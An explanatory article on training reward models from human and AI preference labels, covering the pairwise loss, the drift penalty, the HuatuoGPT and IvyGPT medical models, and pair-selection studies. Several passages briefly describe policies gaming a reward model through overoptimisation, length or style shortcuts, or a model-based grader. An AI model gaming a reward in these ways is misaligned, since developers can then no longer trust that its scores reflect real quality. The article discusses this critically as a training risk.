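# Training reward models from mixed human and AI preference labels on pairs of model responses

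## The training pipeline and an early medical example

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons. A labeler records which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and the network learns to give that response the higher number. Developers then use these numbers as the target when they train a chatbot further. At first the labelers were nearly always people, but people are slow and expensive, and since about 2022 developers have often used another language model instead, or a mix of the two. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, treat people and language models as two sources of preferences, for which the reward model is a proxy. The difficulty with mixing the two sources is knowing how much they agree and what the network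 learns when they don't.

### From raw text to a chatbot

Reward modelling comes late in the training process described in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). In the first stage, pretraining, developers take a language model with random weights and train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions and may well respond to one with more questions.

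Developers next fine-tune the network on example answers. They collect prompts with good responses, written by experts or sometimes by a stronger model, and train the network to reproduce those responses token by token. The fine-tuned model is already a usable chatbot, but developers continue training with comparisons because examples only teach a model to imitate, while comparisons teach it to tell better behaviour from worse. Zeng and colleagues expect that ability to carry over better to prompts nobody wrote an example for.

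To get comparisons, developers sample two answers to the same prompt from the fine-tuned model, which together make a response pair. The answers can differ because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws from those probabilities at random. A person or an AI judge (a language model prompted to compare or score responses) then picks the better answer. The record of that choice is a preference label, called a human label if a person chose and an AI label if a judge model did. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. The answer labelled as better apologises, explains and offers a new date. The other tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

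Once they have enough labels, developers train the reward model and then run reinforcement learning. The chatbot, now called the policy, writes responses to a new batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats for thousands of steps, and no person reads the responses. A reward model trained on a fixed set of labels can score as many responses as the developers can pay to compute, and any flaw in the labels carries over into those scores.

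### Why comparisons

People compare responses because nobody knows how to write a rule that turns "correct, helpful and easy to follow" into something a program can calculate, and the things a program can easily calculate miss most of those qualities. Researchers in medical question answering, for example, have long used scores such as ROUGE, which counts how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. On cMedQA2, a set of Chinese medical questions, an older model called T5, trained on the dataset, scored 20.1 on one version of ROUGE, while ChatGPT scored 12.6. The gap probably has more to do with T5 having learned the dataset's phrasing than with the quality of its medical advice. *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports both figures and warns that such measures may not suit medical questions, since many differently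 worded answers can be right.

Asking people to score answers out of ten avoids the need for the rule, but the scores are inconsistent. One rater may give a 7 where another gives a 5, and raters become more generous after reading several bad answers. Choosing the better of two answers needs no shared scale, but it shows only which answer the rater prefers, not by how much. To turn these choices into scores, developers need to assume how the two are related.

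### The Bradley-Terry model and the pairwise loss

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, A) for the reward model's score for response A to prompt x, and likewise for B. The margin m is the difference, r(x, A) − r(x, B). The Bradley-Terry model then puts the chance that a labeller prefers A at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

This is the logistic function. At a margin of zero it gives 50%, and it climbs towards 100% as the margin grows.

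Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each response has a real value to the labeller, that random noise is added to this value at the moment of judging, and that the labeller picks the response with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the standard Gumbel distribution), the result is exactly the logistic formula. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists used models of this family to describe how people tell similar stimuli apart, and transport economists used them to describe how people choose between ways of travelling through a city. The derivation also assumes that all labellers share one underlying scale and disagree only because of noise, which isn't true of a person and an AI judge whose tastes consistently differ.

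Training picks the weights that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising a loss, which for each pair is

loss = −ln P(the response that won the label beats the other).

If the reward model gives A a score of 2.4 and B a score of 1.4, the margin is 1.0 and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 73%. If the label favours A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If it favours B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The size of the correction scales with the probability that the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A label that contradicts a confident prediction therefore produces the largest correction. This helps when the prediction is wrong but does harm when the label is wrong, and the loss is calculated the same way in both cases.

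The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.4 and 101.4 would have given the same 73% and the same losses. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues note that no unique reward function fits a set of preferences unless someone fixes the score of one reference response. A reward of 2.4 means nothing on its own, and scores from two separately trained reward models aren't on a common scale.

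The common reward model design that Zhong and colleagues describe attaches a small component, the reward head, to an existing language model, the backbone. The reward head outputs the reward as a single number. The backbone is often the fine-tuned model itself.

### The penalty for drifting

A policy trained only on the reward model's score will eventually find responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) warn in *IvyGPT* that, without a constraint, the policy may favour answers that score extremely high but aren't necessarily good.

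The standard guard is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. For HuatuoGPT, the medical chatbot that Zhang and colleagues built, the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises is

r = r_RM − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r_RM is the reward model's score, π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model (here the fine-tuned model) and λ sets the price of drifting. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Take the responses the policy now writes, and for each one take the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did. The divergence is the average of those logarithms. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy comes to favour things the starting model would rarely have written.

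Zeng and colleagues give the exact solution to this trade-off for a fixed reward function. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r_RM/λ), then rescales the results to sum to one. With λ at 0.1, if one response scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7. If it scores a full point higher, the factor is about 22,000. The penalty therefore still allows large shifts from the starting model, and their size depends on the scale of the reward scores. Real training runs stop well short of the exact solution. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.05 in their first version and also updated only the last two layers of the network, a cruder way to limit drift.

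### HuatuoGPT

A team mostly at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data developed HuatuoGPT, a Chinese-language model for medical consultation named after the physician Hua Tuo. They posted a preprint in May 2023. A revised version, *HuatuoGPT, Towards Taming Language Models To Be a Doctor* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), followed in December with a larger base model (13 billion parameters, up from 7 billion) and some changes to the procedure.

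The work started from the observation that ChatGPT and doctors fail in opposite ways. When a user reports stomach pain, ChatGPT apologises, explains that it can't diagnose, and lists rest, warm compresses and over-the-counter medicines. The doctor in the paper's example asks where it hurts, for how long, whether there is vomiting, and what the patient ate last night. After learning that the patient ate crayfish, the doctor suggests acute gastroenteritis. But doctors answering online are in a hurry, so their replies are short, informal and sometimes incoherent. A model trained only on these replies picks up the same habits.

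So the team fine-tuned on data from both ChatGPT and doctors. ChatGPT supplied 61,400 single instructions and 68,888 conversations, which were generated by two copies of it playing doctor and patient. Doctors supplied 69,768 single answers and 25,986 conversations from public datasets. Of the roughly 226,000 items in total, about 42% came from doctors, but a language model first rewrote these to be more detailed and gentler in tone.

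To build training data for the reward model, the team took real patient questions and conversations, sampled several responses to each from the fine-tuned model, and had ChatGPT score them. According to the main text, ChatGPT was to consider informativeness, coherence, adherence to human preferences, and factual accuracy judged against the real doctor's diagnosis. The team trained the reward model on the resulting pairs, with the fine-tuned model as backbone "for better generalization". The December procedure adds a check for position bias, a judge's tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or second). ChatGPT scored each pair once in each order, and only consistent verdicts counted.

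The prompt in the appendix doesn't quite match this description. It gives ChatGPT the conversation, the question and the doctor's reply, labelled as the standard answer, and asks it to rate each of two responses from 1 to 10 on "accuracy, conciseness, and similarity to the standard answer". It omits informativeness and coherence, and conciseness may even conflict with informativeness. If that prompt produced the labels, the reward model learned to favour answers that resemble a doctor's, which is a narrower target than the four qualities in the main text.

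### What the physicians preferred

Physicians then compared HuatuoGPT's answers with those of other models without knowing which model wrote each answer. They assessed diagnosis, treatment advice and knowledge of medicines. The table shows the results from the May preprint and from December. Zhang and colleagues reported only wins and losses in May but counted ties separately in December.

| HuatuoGPT against | Cases | May, 7B model (win–lose) | December, 13B model (win / tie / lose) |
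|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, single question | 100 | 52%–48% | 35 / 32 / 33 |
| GPT-4, single question | 100 | 10.5%–89.5% | 22 / 24 / 54 |
| ChatGPT, multi-turn consultation | 50 | 58%–42% | 27 / 8 / 15 |

The main evidence for the method is the 58% to 42% result over ChatGPT in multi-turn consultations, which comes from only 50 patients. The margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the May figures are compatible with no difference between the models. The larger model did slightly better. Leaving out ties, it won 27 of 42 consultations, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time. On single questions, the small model trained on ChatGPT's answers and labels was about level with ChatGPT and clearly well behind GPT-4. It was perhaps ahead of ChatGPT in conversation.

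Even these numbers call for caution. In the May round each physician judged only one pair of models, so nobody can check whether two physicians would have agreed, and one physician's taste could shift a whole row of results. In December three doctors worked for 200 RMB an hour and 800 RMB in total, and the detailed results add up to 800 verdicts. Taken literally, that pay covers four hours of work, or 18 seconds per verdict. Even if each doctor received 800 RMB, the average would be under a minute, and some verdicts covered whole consultations.

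### What the ablation can and can't show

The December version includes an ablation that compares the full model with one trained without the reinforcement learning stage. GPT-4 judged both models' responses against ChatGPT's, with a tie counted as half a win. On single questions, the full model's win rate was 57.5%, compared with 50.5% for the model without reinforcement learning. In multi-turn consultations, the rates were 66% and 64.5%.

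The stage seems to have helped on single questions but very little in conversation. The 1.5-point gap in conversation is one and a half consultations out of a hundred, and it would be smaller still using GPT-4's votes as listed elsewhere in the same paper, which give the full model 65%. The conversational skill came from the fine-tuning data. A version trained only on doctors' data won 64% of consultations, while one trained only on ChatGPT's data won 43%.

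Even the 7-point gain on single questions needs care, because GPT-4 rated HuatuoGPT higher than the doctors did. On the same hundred questions, HuatuoGPT's win rate against ChatGPT, with ties split, was 51% when doctors judged and 57.5% when GPT-4 did. That 6.5-point gap is nearly as big as the gain. The team point out that nobody had yet studied how well GPT-4 agrees with expert doctors, and they didn't have doctors judge the ablated model.

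The comparison also can't show that ChatGPT's labels were accurate, or that letting ChatGPT see the doctor's answer improved them. Removing reinforcement learning removes the reward model, the labels and the policy training together, so the comparison can only show that the whole stage helped. To test the labels, the team would have needed a second reward model trained on labels from doctors, or from ChatGPT without the doctor's answer, with everything else held fixed.

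The sample answers add little evidence. In May the team showed one example, about small blisters on the hands, in which the model without reinforcement learning asked the patient nothing and the full model asked several follow-up questions. The full model also wrongly told the patient that this kind of eczema comes from a viral infection. In December the team repeated the claim that the full model asks more questions, using a new example about diarrhoea and milk, but in that example both models asked five questions.

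### IvyGPT, and two meanings of "mixed"

In July 2023, between the two versions of HuatuoGPT, Wang and colleagues at Macao Polytechnic University and elsewhere posted a preprint on IvyGPT, another Chinese medical model. Their description of the reward model follows the HuatuoGPT preprint almost word for word. Both use real instructions and conversations, several responses from the fine-tuned model, the same four criteria, and the fine-tuned model as the backbone. Wang and colleagues write that humans score the responses, but in the next sentence they write that "the scoring LLM" assigns the scores, as in HuatuoGPT, which may be a leftover from the borrowed text. They don't give the number of scorers, their medical training or the number of labels, any of which would have settled the question.

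The HuatuoGPT and IvyGPT teams both use the word "mixed" for something other than a pool of human and AI preference labels. The HuatuoGPT team called its method reinforcement learning from AI feedback in May and "mixed feedback" in December, but ChatGPT produced all the labels in both cases. The human part is the doctor's written reply, which ChatGPT was given when scoring. In IvyGPT, "mixed" describes the fine-tuning data, which combines HuatuoGPT's released dataset, cleaned up by ChatGPT, with more doctor-patient conversations from public websites, for a total of 307,038 question-and-answer sets. IvyGPT's preference labels are supposed to be purely human. Pooling human and AI labels is a separate practice with several variants. Zhong and colleagues trace an early case to 2022, when researchers trained one reward model on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness.

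The two projects don't work as an experiment comparing AI labels with human ones, because they differ in more than their labels. IvyGPT starts from a 33-billion-parameter model, more than twice the size of the larger HuatuoGPT. It also uses different fine-tuning data and a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting only a small set of added weights. The tests have nothing in common either. No physician judged IvyGPT. Wang and colleagues measured how close its answers came to real doctors' answers, using word vectors (lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning near each other), and reported a score of 93.58 for IvyGPT and 89.13 for ChatGPT. They also count longer answers as a sign of richer information, although labellers can reward length by mistake. They never tested IvyGPT against HuatuoGPT, and the "HuaTuo" among their baselines is another group's model. A fair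 comparison of labellers would put both kinds of label on the same response pairs, train two reward models from the same backbone, and test them the same way.

The HuatuoGPT group has since dropped most of this pipeline. *HuatuoGPT-3* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) skips the fine-tuning stage and goes straight to reinforcement learning, with no drift penalty. On multiple-choice questions, the model earns a reward for matching the answer key. For open-ended questions, GPT-5 Chat uses a published case report to write a rubric, a short list of weighted clinical points. A small grader model trained on GPT-4.1's judgements then checks which points the response covers. Training adds a stronger model's answer to the policy's own attempts at each prompt, but only while that answer scores higher than all of them. The 27-billion-parameter version scores 71.4 on HealthBench Professional, a set of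 clinical tasks with physician-written rubrics, compared with 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra. Doctors' replies no longer guide the scoring directly, and human judgement now influences the reward mainly through exam keys and case reports. Chen and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out the policy learning to game a model-based grader.

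## How response pairs are drawn from the fine-tuned model

Both answers in a response pair reply to the same prompt. In a conversation, the prompt includes every earlier turn, so both answers must continue the same dialogue. Otherwise the labeller would be comparing two conversations as well as two answers. Meta collected more than a million such pairs, averaging 3.9 turns per dialogue, for an earlier chatbot described in *Llama 2* (2023).

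A score rates a single response, but two scores from the same rater can be turned into a pair. A ranking of several responses contains many pairs. Two responses from different models also make a pair, which looks the same to the labeller, but the fine-tuned model might almost never write one or both of them.

### Sampling the answers

The temperature, T, is the main control on how much two samples differ. Before drawing each token, the program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 67% and 33%.

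*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) found that each model it tested had a temperature below which repeated responses were largely identical, leaving little to compare. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the useful range started at about 0.9. Within that range, lower temperatures worked better because the rejected answers were closer to the preferred ones and so harder to tell apart. The best temperature also changes during training. In *Llama 2*, Meta's researchers sampled 10 to 100 answers and kept the one with the highest reward. The best temperature for the model that had been through reinforcement learning was between 1.2 and 1.3, and the paper recommends readjusting it as training continues.

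Sampling eight answers per prompt instead of two gives 28 pairs to choose from instead of one. Generating text costs much less than paying people to read it, so *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes sampling many answers and labelling only a few well-chosen pairs.

Developers also need to remove duplicate prompts as well as duplicate answers. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most 200 from any one user, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It also avoided splitting any user's prompts between the training set and a test set. Otherwise, prompts that a customer wrote from the same template could appear in both sets and make a reward model look better than it is.

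### From scores and rankings to pairs

After a judge has scored each answer, developers choose which answers to pair. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on training research agents, pairs each of the two highest-scoring attempts at a task with each of the two lowest. Of these four pairs per task, it keeps only those in which the preferred attempt scored strictly higher. This left about 21,000 pairs. Other teams pair only the best answer with the worst, or pair the best with all the others, which produces more pairs with similar scores.

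Ties can be kept instead of dropped. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier method that treats a tie as an even split, averaging the loss for "A won" and the loss for "B won". That average is smallest when the reward model gives the two responses the same score, so training on ties pushes it toward equal scores.

Rankings need more care because the comparisons drawn from them are not independent. If a labeller ranks four answers A, B, C and D from best to worst, the ranking yields six comparisons: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. AB, BC and CD imply the other three, and if the labeller has misjudged A, as many as three comparisons are wrong at once.

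OpenAI ran into this with InstructGPT, whose labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Nine answers give 36 comparisons. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer turned up in several pairs and the network trained on it again each time. The team's solution was to keep all the comparisons from one prompt together in the same batch and average their losses:

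loss for a prompt with K answers = −(1 / C) · Σ ln P(winner beats loser), where C = K(K−1)/2.

Grouping all the comparisons from a prompt means the network reads each answer once rather than once per pair, and a prompt with nine answers counts for no more than a prompt with four. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports much better accuracy on held-out comparisons with this method. The 33,000 training prompts would have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, but comparisons from the same prompt are still not independent, so the number of prompts is the better guide to how much the labellers contributed.

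### What makes a pair informative

Under the pairwise loss, a pair that the reward model already ranks correctly with 98% confidence produces almost no update. The model can learn most from pairs it is unsure about, but people are often unsure about those pairs too. *Llama 2* breaks down the helpfulness reward model's accuracy by how strongly the labeller preferred the winner. Accuracy was 80.7% for "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for "negligibly better" or unsure. Labellers also agreed with each other less on similar answers, so some of those errors are probably noise in the labels.

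Han and colleagues take a more formal approach. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the pairwise loss, but in place of a reward score it puts a constant times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy now makes a response than the starting model did. For each pair, let g be the list of numbers saying how much the margin would change if each weight in the model changed slightly. Averaging the products g·gᵀ over the labelled pairs gives a matrix Σ, which records the combinations of weights that the labels can pin down. With n labels, the expected shortfall from the best possible policy is roughly proportional to

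(1/n) · trace(I · Σ⁻¹),

where the matrix I measures how strongly each combination of weights affects what the policy writes. Han and colleagues prove both an upper and a lower bound of this form. The practical advice is to spend labels on differences that matter to the policy's behaviour and that the other pairs leave uncertain. Near-duplicates have a g close to zero, and labelling more of them hardly helps.

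In the paper's simulations, choosing pairs from the responses the starting model was most likely to write did worse than choosing pairs at random. The paper's selection method also did better on real language models, but only against weak baselines. On a public set of 160,800 dialogue pairs, a model trained on 80,400 selected pairs beat one trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs, as judged by GPT-4.1. All the tests used DPO, so extending the results to reward models is a reasonable guess rather than a finding.

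### Three hard cases

Similar wording is a poor reason to discard a pair of responses unless the difference between them is also trivial. Suppose two answers about paracetamol are identical except that one gives the adult daily limit as 4 grams and the other as 40. A filter for near-duplicate text would remove this pair, but the pair isolates a dangerous error better than almost any other, provided the labeller notices it. If the only difference were "about" in place of "roughly", the label would be random, and recording a tie would be better than forcing a choice.

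Two answers can also be wrong in different ways. Asked when and why the Berlin Wall fell, the model might give the right year and an invented cause in one answer, and the right causes and the wrong year in the other. The label records only which error the labeller minded more, and because the loss uses only the difference between scores, the reward model may score both bad answers highly. Such pairs are common in safety data. In 35% of Meta's safety pairs, both responses were unsafe, and Meta's labellers recorded that separately from their preference. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta let labellers correct mistakes in the answer they preferred for its later image-reading models. Writing a correction takes time, but it adds a good answer to the comparison.

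The third case is a pair that differs only in length, such as a clear paragraph and a padded version of it. It's impossible to tell from one such label whether the labeller values brevity or just skimmed. Over a whole dataset, though, the network can learn any overall preference for longer answers. If the longer answer wins 70% of otherwise even comparisons, the reward model can cut its average loss from 0.69 to 0.61 by scoring longer answers 0.85 higher, without learning anything about content. Developers can reduce the benefit of this shortcut by including pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

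### ActiveUltraFeedback

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of ways to choose pairs. Thirty open-weight models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each answered about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A small helper network predicted the quality of every answer and how uncertain that prediction was. The selection method being tested then picked two answers per prompt. An AI judge, Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B, scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average was labeled as preferred. After every 64 prompts, the helper network trained on the new labels and the cycle repeated.

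The team tried nine selection methods. On each resulting dataset, they trained a new reward model and, separately, a new chatbot using DPO, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter fine-tuned model. The table lists the judge's average scores for the winning and losing answers, then the gains over the starting model. Chatbot gains are averaged over four benchmarks, and reward model gains are on RewardBench 2, which tests how well a scorer picks out the better answers.

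| Method | How it picks the pair | Winner / loser score | Chatbot gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two answers | 4.52 / 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | best of four, and one of the other three | 4.75 / 3.81 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | best and worst after judging all 30 | 4.93 / 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | always Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 4.55 / 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
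| InfoMax | most uncertain comparison | 3.67 / 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | two likely best answers | 4.86 / 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | a safe best answer and its closest rival | 4.86 / 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | a likely best and a likely worst | 4.75 / 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | largest plausible gap in quality | 4.71 / 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

DeltaQwen produced the best chatbot but by far the worst reward model. Its pairs always came from the same two models, so a reward model could fit them by learning to recognise the larger model's style. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor result to this lack of variety. DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two methods the team invented, produced both good chatbots and good reward models. The two methods that looked for the best answers found them, but the models learned little from pairs of excellent answers.

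There is strong evidence that chatbots benefit from training on pairs with wide gaps in quality. Across five random seeds for the selection, pairs chosen by DRTS and DeltaUCB still produced gains of 0.114 and 0.101, more than twice the gain from random pairs. A chatbot trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way beat one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

The case for the new methods is much weaker for reward models. Over the five seeds, the gains fell to 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 for random pairs. The figures in the table also make the new methods look better than they are, because the team tuned the methods' settings separately for each column using these same benchmarks, and random choice has no settings to tune. Both methods beat random pairs by 0.03 to 0.04 on a second set of prompts, so there may be a small real advantage. Random pairs are at least a reasonable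 choice for a reward model, perhaps because it has to rank mediocre answers as well as tell excellent ones from terrible ones.

The model being trained was not among the 30 models. Samples from a single fine-tuned model usually won't differ as much as samples from a tiny model and one a thousand times larger, so a developer using only those samples would find fewer pairs with a wide gap. In a further test with DPO, using only the 15 largest models made the chatbot substantially worse, while using the five largest and five smallest together did nearly as well as using all 30.

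### On-policy pairs or pairs from many models

A pair is on-policy if both responses came from the model now being trained, though many researchers also count samples from the fine-tuned model it started as. The argument for using such pairs is that the reward model will score that model's responses during reinforcement learning, so it should be trained on the same kind of text. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, warns that a curated set of answers can miss failures that appear only when the model generates its own. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) used 2,000 prompts to compare the probabilities that several starting models gave to their own samples and to answers from elsewhere. On average, every model gave higher probabilities to its own samples, which suggests that answers from elsewhere are less typical of what it would write.

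Samples from one model tend to resemble each other, often down to the opening words, and to share the same blind spots. If the model never makes a certain mistake, its pairs can't teach the reward model to penalise that mistake, and reinforcement learning may later push the policy towards it. For this reason, Meta kept public preference data from other models in its mix. It saw no harm from doing so and thought the data might make the reward model harder to exploit.

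In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) compared on-policy and off-policy pairs in DPO training, using an existing reward model as the labeller. On Llama 3.1 8B, on-policy pairs raised the win rate over off-policy pairs by 5.7 points in maths and 7.0 in coding, but lowered it by 2.9 points in creative writing and 3.3 in recommendations. The advantage didn't grow with the length of the answers, so length alone probably doesn't explain it. Drawing answers from both sources with equal probability worked best overall. For another 8-billion-parameter model, the mixture won 20.6% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 15.2% for on-policy pairs alone and 14.2% for off-policy pairs alone.

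These results favour a mixture, but they don't show that a mixture is best for reward models. In DPO the pairs directly change which responses the policy writes, so including a response it would never produce may be of no use. A reward model only has to score responses correctly, and it may benefit from training on an unlikely error before the policy makes it.

### Why pairs go stale

Even perfectly on-policy pairs stop being on-policy once training starts, because the policy moves away from the model that wrote them. The reward model can then become less accurate. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward model for Alibaba's first Qwen chatbots picked the preferred response 74.8% of the time when the responses came from models that hadn't been through reinforcement learning, and 69.7% of the time when some came from models that had. Part of that drop may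 have a different cause, since better models write answers that are closer in quality and therefore harder for anyone to compare.

The usual remedy is to keep collecting new pairs. Over five versions of its chatbot, Meta gathered human labels in weekly batches and collected fresh pairs from the latest version before each new round of tuning. By contrast, most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that hadn't yet had any reinforcement learning. Older rounds are still useful. When Meta trained its third version only on answers sampled from the second, the chatbot got worse at rhyming poems, so Meta went back to including the best answers from every earlier version. That problem came from the policy's training data rather than the reward model's, but discarding old pairs carries a similar risk.

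*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes reusing the old labels with new weights, which is cheaper than collecting new ones. Each pair's weight is the probability that the current policy would write those two responses, divided by the probability that the original model would. If the policy is now three times as likely to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the pair's weight is 1.5. The method retrains the reward model on the reweighted pairs after each policy update. But reweighting can't help with responses unlike any in the old pairs, which are the ones the reward model is most likely to get wrong.

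For those, developers need new labels, and AI judges produce them much faster than people do. The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback could score about 12,000 samples an hour, while Meta's human labels arrived once a week. So in a mixed dataset, the human-labeled responses may well come from an older version of the model than the AI-labeled ones.

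## Informativeness, coherence and factual accuracy as labelling criteria

People and AI judges need a definition of "better" before they can label a pair. The HuatuoGPT team's criteria included informativeness, coherence and factual accuracy, and other projects score much the same qualities under names such as coverage, clarity and correctness. Each of these qualities is easy to confuse with another. If a person and an AI judge use the same word for different qualities, they'll disagree even when both read carefully, and the pooled labels won't show why.

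### Informativeness and length

An informative response tells the reader what they need to know, given what they asked. The labelling guidelines in OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) define good coverage as including only important information and leaving out nothing more important, so padding lowers the score. A labeller can test whether a sentence is padding by asking whether the reader would lose anything they needed without it.

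Giving length its own scale is one way to keep it out of the other scores. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate verbosity from 0 to 4 for *HelpSteer2*, a preference dataset from Nvidia. The ratings were relative to what the prompt called for, so two responses of equal length can get different ratings. In one example, the user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether a paragraph about a pop song contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for correctness, 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity. A full sentence saying the same thing is equally correct, but it gets 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity.

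Longer answers often contain more information, so labellers fall into the habit of rewarding length. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained an OpenAI model to summarise Reddit posts, and it learned to write longer summaries. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones, and adjusting for length lowered that preference by about five percentage points, to about 65%.

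### Coherence and fluency

In a coherent response, the sentences connect, don't contradict each other, and are easy to follow as a whole. Fluency concerns only whether individual sentences are well formed. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, use this distinction, which comes from SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries with human ratings. An answer is fluent but incoherent if it tells a patient in perfect English to take a tablet with food and, two lines later, to take it on an empty stomach. An answer with a few missing articles can still be entirely coherent.

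Some widely copied guidelines treat clarity and correct English as a single criterion. The labelling instructions in *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) define a coherent summary as easy to understand and free of English errors, then add that clarity matters more than grammar. A prompt in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses nearly the same definition but omits that last point. A judge following this prompt could reasonably mark down a clear answer for a typo.

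A response can also be coherent without being true. In another HelpSteer2 example, the user asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema, and the response attributes eczema to a tainted body and soul and recommends spiritual guidance. It is rated 3 out of 4 for coherence and 0 for correctness.

### Factual accuracy, faithfulness and tone

A response is factually accurate if its claims about the world are true. This differs from agreement with a supplied text, which researchers often call faithfulness. Stiennon and colleagues used the word "accuracy" for faithfulness, and their labellers judged how far the statements in a summary appeared in the post being summarised. If the post gives the wrong year for an event, correcting the year in the summary makes the summary factually accurate but unfaithful to the post.

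*RAG-Reward* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter form of faithfulness to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Its "hallucination" criterion requires the model to follow those documents even where they contradict what it learned in training. This makes sense for a tool that summarises contracts, but if the documents are wrong, a reward model trained on these labels learns to prefer the wrong answer.

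*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these qualities under "truthfulness". A truthful response should be consistent with the instructions, with real-world knowledge and with itself. A low score could therefore mean a false claim, a departure from the source or incoherence.

A response can sound confident without being accurate. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), a study of AI-judged investment memos, cites earlier findings that AI judges reward confident phrasing whether or not the reasoning is sound. UltraFeedback has a separate honesty aspect, which covers whether the uncertainty a response expresses matches the model's knowledge. A correct answer full of needless doubt should score well on truthfulness and worse on honesty. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a response that declines because the model has no internet access should rate above one that makes up facts.

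The criteria also differ in what a labeller needs to apply them. A labeller can judge coherence from the conversation alone but also needs the source text to judge faithfulness. Judging informativeness sometimes takes expertise. Anyone can spot padding, but noticing that advice about a painkiller omits a dangerous interaction takes medical knowledge. Factual accuracy usually needs outside checking. HelpSteer2's annotators recorded how confident they were in each correctness rating and could mark themselves unsure when they couldn't verify a key claim. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) encouraged annotators of a later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, to check claims with a web search but banned them from using language models, which also keeps AI judgements out of the human labels.

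### From several scores to one label

The pairwise loss needs a winner, or at least a tie, so someone has to trade the criteria off against each other. The labeller can do it mentally and give one overall judgement. The prompt in *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) works this way: it defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality for an AI judge, then requests a single verdict. Alternatively, the labeller scores each criterion and the developer combines the scores with a formula, usually a weighted sum:

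S = w_I · informativeness + w_C · coherence + w_F · factual accuracy.

Suppose response A scores 5 for informativeness, 5 for coherence and 2 for accuracy on scales from 1 to 5, while response B scores 3, 4 and 5 respectively.

| Rule | A | B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 12 | 12 | tie |
| Double weight on accuracy | 14 | 17 | B |
| Double weight on informativeness | 17 | 15 | A |
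| Double weight on both | 19 | 20 | B |
| Accuracy first | 2 | 5 | B |

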